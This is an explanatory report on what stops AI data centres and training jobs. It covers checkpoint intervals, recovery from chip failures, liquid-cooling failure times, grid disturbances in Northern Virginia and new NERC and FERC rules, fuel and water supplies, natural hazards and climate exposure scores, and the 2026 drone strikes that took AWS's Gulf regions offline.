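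In the larger of the two research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, hardware failures affected only about 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the chip time, because large jobs are the most likely to fail. Large jobs can also disrupt small ones. When one job on 1,024 chips kept failing, the scheduling software restarted it 35 times. Because it had priority over smaller jobs, it interrupted other jobs 548 times in total. The failure cascaded through the job queue, and most of the work that stopped had no physical link to the faulty server.

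### How often to save

A checkpoint limits the loss from a failure to the work done since the last save. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes more time. The usual way to balance the two is a rule named after John Young and John Daly.

Suppose that saving pauses training for *w* minutes, that a failure comes every *M* minutes on average, and that the operator saves every *T* minutes. Saving then takes up a share *w/T* of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys *T*/2 minutes of work, which is a share *T*/(2*M*) of the time. The total loss is

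w/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to *T*, which is −w/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero. That gives the Young–Daly interval

T = √(2wM)

At this interval the two kinds of loss are equal and add up to √(2w/M). If saving takes one minute and failures are three hours apart, the interval is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes, and about 10.5% of the time is lost.

| Pause for each save | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
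|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 5 seconds | 3 hours | 5.5 minutes | 3.0% |
| 1 minute | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 5 seconds | 18 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 9.6% |

These figures exclude restart time. A ten-minute restart every three hours would take up another 5.6% of the cluster's time. The rule also assumes that the time between failures is much longer than the interval and the restart, so it is only a rough guide for a cluster that fails every 18 minutes.

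Shortening the pause helps a great deal, and modern software does this by saving in the background. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each chip save its part of the model to a fast drive in the same server while training continues, and that the system then copy the checkpoint to more durable storage.

The copy in more durable storage matters most when a whole site fails. Checkpoints stored closest to the chips are the fastest to save and load, but a fire or flood can destroy them along with the chips. Even if the storage survives, the operator can't read it while the site has no power or nobody is allowed in, as happened to undamaged servers in Strasbourg. To resume training elsewhere, the operator needs a recent copy at another site and a cluster there with enough suitable chips. Meta's system saves to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes,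 but "remote" means separate from the training servers, not necessarily at another site.

The Young–Daly rule is a poor guide to how often to make off-site copies. It gives an interval of 54 hours if the operator expects to lose the site once in ten years and each copy pauses work for one minute. That interval keeps the average loss low, but an operator may well be unwilling to lose two days of work on thousands of chips. Copying every hour would take at most 1.7% of the time, and less if it happened in the background.

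### Recovering without stopping every chip

Restarting the whole training job after a failure works reasonably well at moderate scale. Llama 3's training run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and Meta's later job on 32,000 chips reached 95–97%. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

Salpekar and colleagues found that the method broke down at about 100,000 chips. A restart took up to ten minutes, partly because setting up the connections took about 200 seconds at 98,000 chips, up from 17 seconds at 16,000. The first step after a restart could also take several minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart left eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

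Their remedy was to let the groups of chips fail separately. They divided the 98,000 chips into 12 groups of 8,192, spread over four buildings. If a chip fails, its group stops and the other eleven continue with slightly less data per step. Once the failed group is ready, it copies the current state of the model from a healthy group. It contributes zeros to the next total, and after that step all twelve are identical again. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that training would then stop completely for only three minutes after each failure and run on eleven groups for another seven. Useful training time would be

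(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This figure is based on a single short test at full scale. In that test, training stopped for about three minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, nearly five minutes in all. The figure assumes a shorter total delay, which depends on two software fixes that the team had not yet tried at that scale. With the measured delays, the result would be about 72%. The benefit also depends on how often failures occur. With one failure every 50 minutes, restarting everything would achieve 80%, and the new method about 93%.

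Salpekar and colleagues tested on 256 chips whether varying the number of chips during training produces a worse model. Progress fluctuated more along the way, but they found no distinguishable difference by the end.

Each group sits inside one building, so the same method might let training survive the loss of a building, but the test did not show this because it stopped only one group. In general, there is little evidence for choosing between recovery methods. *FailBench* (2026) tests eight of them on seven ways of distributing a training job, and reports that no earlier study had compared them across such a range on the same cluster.

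### Seconds to overheating

All these methods need a building that still supplies power and cooling. Cooling failures are rare. They caused only 2 of the 678 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job, while faults in the chips' memory caused 155. But spare servers and restarts are of little use when a cooling failure affects a whole hall.

For *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, researchers at Binghamton University switched off both coolant pumps in a rack of 14 liquid-cooled servers. They timed how long the processors took to start throttling, which means cutting their own speed to produce less heat. The servers with the most powerful processors gave these results:

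| Load on the processor | Coolant at 45 °C | Coolant at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

Load mattered more than coolant temperature, which is a problem for AI training because training keeps the chips busy. Throttling protects a chip from damage, but in synchronous training it also slows every other chip in the job.

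The processors in this 2017 experiment were rated at 160 watts. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency* requests new tests at up to 1,000 watts per chip. The only figure for high-power chips comes from Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, which puts the time to the thermal limit at under a second. Vertiv sells power and cooling equipment, so an independent measurement would be useful.

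The type of liquid cooling also makes a difference. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate how long computers can run normally after the pumps lose power:

- **Cold plates with a coolant that stays liquid:** seconds.
- **Cold plates with a coolant that boils:** about 30 to 60 seconds, because boiling continues to carry heat away for a while.
- **Servers submerged in a tank:** minutes, and often tens of minutes, because the tank holds so much liquid.

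Standby generators can take up to a minute to restore cooling. That is usually soon enough in an air-cooled hall, so most operators have saved money by putting the computers but not the cooling on a UPS. With cold plates, the same arrangement can fail during an ordinary power cut even if every generator starts as planned. ASHRAE considers it likely that much of the existing backup infrastructure, probably worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, would not protect liquid-cooled servers. Davis and Bizo propose a fairly simple remedy, which is to put the coolant pumps on a UPS as well.

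Liquid cooling also allows small faults to affect more equipment. A leak in one server can force staff to shut down everything on the same coolant loop while they isolate and repair the leak.

Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* reports advice to move work elsewhere before the servers throttle. That is realistic for a service that already has copies running in another hall, but a training job like Meta's could complete only one step in 23 seconds.

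None of this is specific to AI, since a bank's database on liquid-cooled servers would have the same few seconds. But AI chips are the main reason operators are installing liquid cooling on a large scale.

### Power that rises and falls in unison

In synchronous training, chips calculate at the same time and then wait for one another, so their power demand rises and falls together. Shannon Miller, who runs the power company Mainspring Energy, said that half the demand of a 1,000 MW site can disappear and return every few seconds. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, including Miller, for *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* (2026).

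The swings also wear out equipment inside the facility. Malik's interviewees described cracked gas turbines and broken cranks in gas engines that supply data centres. Some of the batteries that smooth the swings have lasted only months or even weeks before operators had to replace them. A person involved in financing data centres said some of the centres were running only about 80% of the time, which would mean about 73 days a year out of service.

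That last figure comes from one unnamed person and may describe very few sites. Several of the people quoted sell equipment that would solve the problem, and the article gives no failure rates. Still, almost all the interviewees, who included grid operators, insurers and regulators as well as suppliers, said the physical stress was evident. Such wear could also be a common cause of failure, because identical batteries or generators that go through the same swings every few seconds may wear out at about the same time. A spare that has shared the load will be as worn as the unit it replaces.

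Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an account of its newest AI data centres, lists three ways to reduce power fluctuations. Software can give the chips extra work when activity drops, the chips can enforce their own power limits, and on-site energy storage can absorb the remaining fluctuations. According to Malik, critics object that the extra work wastes electricity.

Smoothing out abrupt changes in power can prolong a stall. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately stopped one group of chips in their test, all 98,000 chips stalled and their power demand fell at once. The drop triggered the smoothing mechanism, which added 45 seconds to the stall. The team has since devised a way to avoid the delay.

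### Leaving out backup power for the chips

Training jobs stop so often for other reasons that some operators question whether they need backup power at all. Microsoft omitted on-site generators, UPS systems and dual power cords for the AI chips at Fairwater, the AI data centre near Atlanta that it presented in November 2025. It relies instead on a grid connection chosen for its reliability. Microsoft says the site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, for the price of 99.9%.

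The reasoning is sound for training. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a job on 16,384 chips would stop unexpectedly about 2,800 times a year. A few power cuts would add little to that number, although restarting a whole site takes longer than replacing one server. Microsoft also saves money and finishes construction sooner.

Chips without batteries stop producing heat the moment the grid fails, so the design removes the danger that batteries keep them running after the pumps have stopped. It does not protect the chips if the pumps fail while the grid is still working.

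The argument depends on how long the power cuts last. An average of 53 minutes a year could mean one nine-hour blackout a decade, and Microsoft's figure describes what the site is capable of, not its past performance. The argument also depends on the type of work, and Microsoft presents Fairwater as flexible enough for the full range of AI workloads. A service that answers users' requests on chips without backup power fails when the grid does, unless copies elsewhere take over. Microsoft's statement covers only the AI chips, so the site's storage and network may have backup power.

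### Training, inference and the services people rely on

Inference is much closer to ordinary cloud computing than training is. An operator runs many copies of the finished model, each on one or a few servers, and the copies don't need to exchange results. If a service runs 100 copies and loses one, it still has 99% of its capacity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that a failed copy can restart in less than a minute, because it only has to reload the model and has no unfinished work to recover. According to the same guide, training by reinforcement learning can combine the two kinds of work. Some copies of the model generate answers, others score them, and only the part of the cluster that updates the model needs checkpoints.

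An interruption to inference does harm immediately, whereas a training run that loses a day finishes a day later. A hospital or emergency service that loses its AI system for a day can't make up for it by handling the missed requests the next day. The system's operator needs spare capacity that is already running, and copies in the same hall give little protection because they share pumps and switchboards.

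Davis and Bizo point out that much of the cooling equipment was designed for scientific computing, which runs in batches and can tolerate interruptions. Many products therefore lack the spare parts that a round-the-clock service needs and aren't designed to be repaired while running. Software can compensate by moving work between machines, but only if the service has somewhere else to run.

Large synchronous training jobs are far more fragile than ordinary cloud computing when a single chip, cable or cooling loop fails, although they usually lose only minutes of work. Inference withstands these small faults about as well as an ordinary cloud service, but it is more fragile when a whole hall loses cooling, because chips cooled by cold plates overheat in seconds, while air-cooled chips take minutes. The most serious case for the public is a critical service whose copies all run in one liquid-cooled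 building.

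## What outside the site can stop an undamaged data centre?

An undamaged data centre can still stop if electricity, fuel, water or data fails to reach it. These supplies travel along routes that other companies own and that neighbouring sites often share. How long the data centre can run without each one depends on what the operator stores on site.

### How long a site can run on its own

| Supply that fails | How long the site usually keeps running | What then stops |
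|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Minutes on batteries, then as long as the generators have fuel | Everything, if the generators don't start |
| Diesel deliveries during a blackout | At least 12 hours at most sites | The generators and all they supply |
| Piped gas for on-site power | Minutes, without a second fuel or a grid connection | The power plant, then the computers |
| Water for evaporative cooling | About 12 hours, if the tanks are full | Cooling, then the computers |
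| Fibre | As long as the power lasts | Services to outside users, at once |

Simonovich and Beato say most data centres aim for 12 hours of backup fuel and water, so some will have less. A site like Microsoft's Fairwater, which has no backup power for its AI chips, loses its computing as soon as the grid fails.

A large site running on diesel generators needs frequent fuel deliveries. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so 100 MW of computers need about 25,000 litres an hour, or 300,000 litres for twelve hours, before counting the cooling. A large road tanker carries about 35,000 litres, so the site needs a delivery every 84 minutes. A 500 MW site needs one every 17 minutes. The tankers need open roads, and the depot that fills them needs electricity for its pumps. In a regional blackout, the area's data centres, hospitals and water companies all start ordering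 diesel at about the same time.

Water is just as bulky. At the rates Zhang and colleagues simulated, a 100 MW site with cooling towers would use between 0.5 and 3.2 million litres in 12 hours, and the upper figure is more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. According to The Star's *The hidden threat to the AI boom no one is talking about* (2026), Microsoft says its newer AI design consumes no water for cooling, and Google says it chooses air cooling or recycled water where local sources are at high risk. But recycled water comes from a treatment works, which needs power. A site that needs no cooling water may also need water for firefighting, and firefighting water ran out during the fire at Google's Paris region.

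If a data centre loses its fibre connections, its computers keep running. A training job whose data is already on site can continue, but it can't send checkpoints to another site. Inference for outside users stops immediately, and engineers who work remotely may lose access to the machines. Operators therefore buy two or more routes. Cables from different companies can run through the same duct or over the same bridge, so an operator may have fewer independent routes than contracts.

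### The grid's dependence on data centres

Data centres rely on the grid for power, and their demand now affects the grid's stability. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment. If a large load suddenly disappears, the frequency rises because generation exceeds demand, and the voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Grid operators have always planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but not of an equally large group of customers.

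That happened in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. The main account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid.

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. The protection system correctly disconnected the line. Automatic controls then reconnected it three times from each end, because many faults are brief and clear by themselves. Because this fault was permanent, each reconnection caused another voltage dip. The voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

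| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total. Over the same period, about 1,500 MW of load left the grid, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own protection systems had moved the load to backup power, and the utility had disconnected none of it. About 60 separate connection points at 25 to 30 substations each lost between 2 and 85 MW (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*, slides).

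When NERC asked the owners what had happened, it found three main patterns of behaviour:

- **Battery UPS:** the batteries take over during the dip and return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.
- **Rotary UPS:** a spinning flywheel carries the load while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch back to the grid by hand.
- **Dip counters:** some data centres count disturbances. Typically, after three within a minute, the controls move the site to backup power, where it stays until somebody reconnects it.

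The counters explain most of the loss. About 1,260 MW disappeared at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The setting is prudent for a single site, since repeated dips may be the start of a longer failure. But many sites had the same setting and experienced the same dips, so the setting was a common cause of the loss across buildings that shared no equipment.

The grid withstood the disturbance. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and settled within about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support voltage. The data centres also kept running, but on backup power, their last protection against an outage.

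The disconnections have since grown. On 17 February 2025, data centres in the same area disconnected about 1,500 MW of load, according to PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reported that NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put the loss at 1,800 MW.

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia, and about 3,800 MW of data-centre load transferred to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. The first 2,970 MW transferred in response to the fault. This transfer disturbed the voltage further, which caused another 1,099 MW to transfer, according to Brian Starling of the local utility, Dominion Energy.

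The second wave is a clear example of interdependence. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, which is more than the total. PJM does not explain the difference, but some load may have come back between the waves. PJM measured a fall in demand across its territory from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW, or nearly 4%. It brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and NERC's standards allow 30.

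No blackout followed any of these three events. They would have affected the data centres more seriously if the sites had stayed on backup power for long. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, 3,800 MW of diesel generation burns about 950,000 litres, or 27 tanker loads, an hour.

### Who should adapt, the grid or the data centre?

Grid operators want data centres to "ride through" brief disturbances, which means staying connected while the voltage or frequency is abnormal and the protection system clears the fault. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the fault in the 2026 event had cleared normally and the data centres were too sensitive. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose power electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances, and it adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

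The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied to NERC that any guidance should reflect the technical limits of data-centre equipment and not single out one industry, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. The accidents described earlier lend some support to the point about technical limits. In Sydney and in the Netherlands the voltage recovered almost at once, but the cooling did not. A site gains very little if its chips keep running through a voltage dip but its chillers shut down, so operators would have to make pumps, chillers and controllers as tolerant of dips as the computers.

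In 2025, NERC recommended that utilities consider voltage-sensitive customers when they set automatic reclosing, which had turned one fault into six dips. It also advised agreeing in advance how quickly large loads may reconnect, because 1,500 MW returning at once would itself disturb the grid.

Over the following two years, regulators went from giving advice to imposing obligations. In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert, the middle of its three tiers, after several unexpected losses of 1,000 MW or more, most of them in 2024 and 2025, as Utility Dive reported. Responses to the alert showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures. NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load, and computer models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance.

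NERC then raised the alert to Level 3, its highest, on 4 May with *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert covers new and existing sites, including those with their own power plants next door. Its seven "essential actions" are not mandatory and there is no penalty for ignoring them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). But recipients had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by 3 August.

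The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, made the work compulsory on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires NERC to file a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for more by 1 March 2027. Until then, data centres had counted mainly as ordinary customers. According to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, the order makes it possible for the first time to hold data centres themselves accountable under the same law as power stations and transmission companies.

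By October, the draft standards covered computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, but they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

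The rule most relevant to the Virginia events would be a minimum requirement for riding through disturbances. Wharton said in August that the first NERC standards would not include one, and that he expected it to follow in 2027. PJM is trying to move faster, and in a filing of 16 November it proposed ride-through requirements for computing loads above 50 MW from 16 January 2027 (PJM, 2026). New sites would have to comply before connecting, but the rule would not bind existing ones before January 2028. PJM already supplies about 10,000 MW of such load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

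PJM says its rule would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had been following it. According to PJM (2026), the grid operators MISO, which covers much of the central United States, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, have advanced similar standards, as have the utilities Dominion and American Electric Power.

### Generating power on site

A data centre with its own power plant can avoid grid disturbances and does not have to wait years for a grid connection. But it must provide its own backup for generator failures, whereas the grid can draw on hundreds of other power stations when one fails.

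Suppose a site needs 100 MW and installs 20 MW gas generators, so five must be running. If each generator is out of service 5% of the time for repair or maintenance, independently of the others, how often the site has full power depends heavily on the number of spares.

| Generators installed | Time with full power | Time short of full power, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.4% | 83 days |
| 6 | 96.7% | 12 days |
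| 7 | 99.62% | 33 hours |
| 8 | 99.96% | 3 hours |

The 5% is only an illustration, and a shortfall usually means losing one generator's output, not all power. But the site has to buy about 60% more generating capacity than it uses to reduce shortfalls to a few hours a year. The table also assumes that generators fail independently, but all eight may burn gas from one pipeline. A site can store days of diesel in tanks, but storing an equivalent amount of gas is much harder.

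Gas supply can depend on electricity, since some wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors run on grid power. In Texas in February 2021, extreme cold froze gas equipment, and the resulting gas shortages caused power cuts. The power cuts then stopped some of the facilities that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortages worse. A data centre with its own power plant on the same gas system would have avoided the grid power cuts but would still have been exposed to the gas shortages.

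Without the grid, the generators also have to handle the abrupt power swings of AI training by themselves, which may explain some of the cracked turbines that Malik's interviewees described. Keeping a grid connection solves this and provides a second source of power, but the utility then has to hold capacity ready for a customer who may need all of it without warning, and will presumably charge for that.

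On-site generation therefore improves resilience most when the site also has a grid connection. A site that generates its own power instead of using the grid depends on fewer organisations, but more heavily on each.

### Generators above the flood, pumps below it

Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan on the evening of 29 October 2012, and most of the area had no grid power for about four days. Several data centres there had generators on upper floors, above the floodwater, but their main fuel tanks and the pumps that sent diesel upstairs were in the basements.

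The fuel system was arranged this way because thousands of litres of diesel high in an office building are a fire hazard, and New York's rules limited how much a building could store there. The small tanks beside the generators held enough fuel for a few hours and had to be refilled by the pumps.

At the hosting company Datagram, water disabled the fuel pumps and the generators stopped, which took BuzzFeed, Gawker and *The Huffington Post* offline. Peer 1, another hosting company nearby, had the same problem but kept running because its staff and customers carried diesel up 17 flights of stairs in buckets. Bellevue Hospital had its generators on the 13th floor and its fuel pumps in the flooded basement. People carried fuel upstairs there too, but the hospital still had to evacuate its patients.

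None of these generators was faulty, and all would have passed a check that they stood above the expected flood level. The useful check is to trace the supply from each generator back to the street and identify what every part needs, including the pump's electricity and the switch that starts the pump.

Carrying fuel in buckets worked because the load was small. A generator supplying 1 MW burns about 250 litres of fuel an hour, or 12.5 buckets of 20 litres. A 100 MW AI data centre would need about 1,250 buckets an hour.

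### Other natural hazards

Sandy's flood damaged equipment inside the buildings, but a storm can also stop an undamaged data centre by bringing down power lines and blocking the roads that fuel tankers use. A site with 12 hours of diesel can keep running if either the grid or the roads are working again within that time.

Wildfires can stop a data centre before they reach it. In October 2019 the Californian utility PG&E cut power to more than two million people, some for days, so that its lines would not start fires in high winds. Smoke can clog the filters of halls that use outside air, and an evacuation order keeps out staff and fuel deliveries. The power cut and the evacuation order are examples of logical dependence.

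Hot weather reduces the capacity of cooling equipment just as the grid is under most strain. In July 2022, temperatures in Britain passed 40 °C for the first time, and cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centres in London. The same heatwave stopped both data centres of a London hospital trust.

An earthquake can disrupt power and fuel supplies beyond the area where it breaks pipes, tips over racks and severs underground cables. After the 2011 earthquake off north-eastern Japan, the loss of power stations led to rolling blackouts around Tokyo, hundreds of kilometres from the epicentre. Damaged refineries and blocked roads made fuel scarce at the same time.

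Geomagnetic storms do almost all their damage through the grid. Charged particles from the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives slowly varying currents through long transmission lines. These currents push transformer cores past their magnetic limit. The transformers then heat up, distort the supply and draw extra reactive power, which lowers the grid's voltage, and protective equipment may disconnect parts of the grid. In March 1989, a geomagnetic storm brought down Québec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for around nine hours.

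A data centre with 12 hours of fuel could have run through that blackout. A storm that damaged many large transformers would be far worse, because replacements are already scarce. Estimates of how likely an extreme storm is differ widely. In 2012, Pete Riley calculated that there was about a 12% chance in a decade of a storm as strong as that of 1859, the most famous on record. In 2019, David Moriña and colleagues estimated that chance at between 0.46% and 1.88%. Both extrapolated from a few extreme storms, and they estimated the chance of the storm itself. The chance of a long blackout also depends on the state of the grid.

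### What exposure scores predict

First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) is the broadest recent assessment of climate hazards. The company, which models climate risk, scored 97 markets, meaning cities or regions where investors can buy or build data centres. Some accounts of the study describe its best-known figure, 79%, as a share of markets, and others as a share of capacity.

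First Street found that 79% of the world's data-centre capacity is in markets with elevated flood, wind or wildfire risk. The share of markets at elevated risk could be quite different, since a few markets hold much of the capacity. First Street scored each market as a whole, so the figure does not mean that these hazards threaten 79% of data centres. Readers could easily make that mistake because First Street also says that 79% of capacity "is exposed to acute hazards".

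On a second measure, which covers slower hazards, 54% of capacity is in markets with high heat or drought risk. The regions rank differently on the two measures.

| Region | Flood, wind or wildfire | Heat or drought |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 86% | 50% |
| Asia-Pacific | 60% | 89% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 25% | 46% |
| World | 79% | 54% |

The Star's article gives Asia-Pacific the highest share of capacity at risk, at 89%, which is true of heat and drought only.

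A market counts as exposed to floods if more than 7.5% of its area would be under at least 10 cm of water, and to wind if average maximum speeds reach 55 miles (89 km) an hour. The thresholds are 50 days a year above 90 °F (32 °C) for heat and 15 consecutive weeks for drought. Most sites in a market just over the flood threshold could escape the water, but they might still lose power if their substation is in the flooded area. A market-wide score is therefore better suited to assessing shared disruptions like this than to predicting damage at one address.

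First Street says disruption becomes materially more likely above its thresholds, but it publishes no outage rates for markets above and below them, so nobody can convert a score into expected hours of downtime. First Street's case study of the 2025 Texas floods describes damaged substations, longer use of diesel and blocked access, but does not name a data centre that went down. The report also gives world data centre capacity as about 114 MW, which must mean gigawatts.

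In the other case study, the London heatwave, data centres failed even though First Street ranks London as the second least risky of its 97 markets. The heat exceeded what their cooling could handle, and London's milder climate had given engineers little reason to plan for 40 °C. A site in a hotter city, with cooling designed for that climate, might have had no trouble in the same heat. Predicting an outage requires knowing the hazard, the site's design limits and the state of its outside supplies, but First Street's scores measure only the hazard.

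The scores also leave out hazards unrelated to climate. The San Francisco Bay Area is among the ten least risky markets, despite its earthquakes. Stockholm, Oslo and Montréal are also in the ten. They are cool and relatively safe from storms, but they lie at the high latitudes where geomagnetic storms are strongest. The Montréal market includes Quebec, whose grid collapsed during a geomagnetic storm in 1989.

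## What did the 2026 strikes on data centres show?

Unlike a natural hazard, an attacker can strike again while the operator is still recovering. In 2026 Iran struck data centres in the Gulf, Russia struck them in Ukraine, and Ukraine struck them in Russia. Amazon and the Russian internet company Yandex both lost further capacity within days or weeks of the first hit.

Most of these sites ran ordinary cloud, hosting or telecom services, so they are only indirect evidence about AI clusters. Yandex was the exception, with three AI supercomputers at two of its sites.

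### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 16:30 local time on 1 March, "objects" hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to the company's first notice, quoted in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. The fire department turned off the power to the facility, including its generators, while it fought the fire, so backup power was no help, as in Strasbourg. 404 Media reported that AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

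By 2 March, two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region had no power, according to bne IntelliNews' *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A zone in the Bahrain region failed the same morning, and AWS at first described the failure as a localised power issue.

About 36 hours after the first impact, AWS attributed the damage to drones in a statement reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). The company said drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE and one struck near a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged structures and disrupted the power supply, and in some cases firefighting added water damage. Two UAE zones were "significantly impaired". The third was operating normally, except for some services that depended on the other two. Across both regions, at least 25 AWS services were down and 34 more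 were running poorly.

AWS tried to restore services without waiting for building repairs. According to its status messages, collected in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, engineers started with S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database, because many other AWS services need them. They changed S3's software so it could run on the equipment that still worked. Customers in the UAE could soon save new files and read them back, but full access to older files had to wait for physical repairs. AWS also limited how many new virtual servers customers could start anywhere in the region, including in the third zone.

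Its forecasts for Bahrain became steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected in Bahrain |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:03 UTC | Recovery in "many hours" |
| 2 March, 14:23 UTC | Recovery in at least a day |
| 3 March, 16:40 UTC | No estimate, and advice to move to other regions |
| 30 April | Recovery in several months |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in Bahrain |

The times in March come from Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an automatic log of status messages. Pingoru lists the incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, although the region was still out of service. MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on AWS, also marked the incident as resolved, on 3 September, but explained in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that the problem was continuing and that it had changed the label only to tidy its status page. Average outage lengths calculated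 from such logs will therefore be too short.

Reuters reported that the outages affected some banking operations. On 11 March a strike also hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's armed forces and Revolutionary Guard. The strike disrupted salary payments, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*.

### When did Bahrain lose its second zone?

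Amazon said on 23 March that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region, according to TechCentral's *AWS again disrupted by drone attacks in Middle East* (2026). But AWS's September statement dates the disruption of the second zone to April. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reports that AWS did not list the March disruption as a new event on its public dashboard, so the dashboard does not resolve the discrepancy.

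Software companies that rented capacity in Bahrain kept their own logs, which narrow the range of possible dates considerably. The entries below come from MongoDB, Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) and Elastic's *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026).

| Date | State of the Bahrain region |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Kong's service is available, on fewer zones than normal |
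| 23–24 March | Kong sees more errors, and Elastic warns of a further disruption |
| 25 March | MongoDB, citing AWS, still lists only one impaired zone |
| 26 March | MongoDB's customers cannot modify their databases, and some databases may not work |
| 1 April | MongoDB's databases are down, and nobody can move them or restore them from backups |
| 2 April | Kong declares an outage of indefinite length |

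The region apparently failed in two steps. Drone activity disrupted it on 23 March, and by the afternoon of 1 April it was no longer usable. If AWS gave the correct month and the loss of the second zone stopped MongoDB's databases, that zone failed on 1 April. AWS has not said whether a new strike caused the failure or equipment affected in March got worse.

Whichever date is used, customers had at least three weeks between the two losses. AWS had been advising them since the first loss to move their work to other regions, and most did.

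### What AWS could not recover

On 15 September AWS announced that some customer data was permanently lost, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. In Bahrain, the loss covers all data that customers had stored only in that region. AWS wrote that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". In the UAE, the loss is limited to data that customers had stored only in the zone that caught fire on 1 March.

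A Bahrain customer could therefore have followed the usual advice to keep copies in several zones and still lost all their data. AWS has not published how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

The September statement also counts the third UAE zone as "affected", although it was operating normally in March. AWS gives no reason. The zone may have suffered damage later, or it may depend on shared equipment and software that have not recovered.

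AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The article also carried a Reuters report that the UAE is revising its plans for a large AI campus.

### Russian strikes on data centres in Kyiv

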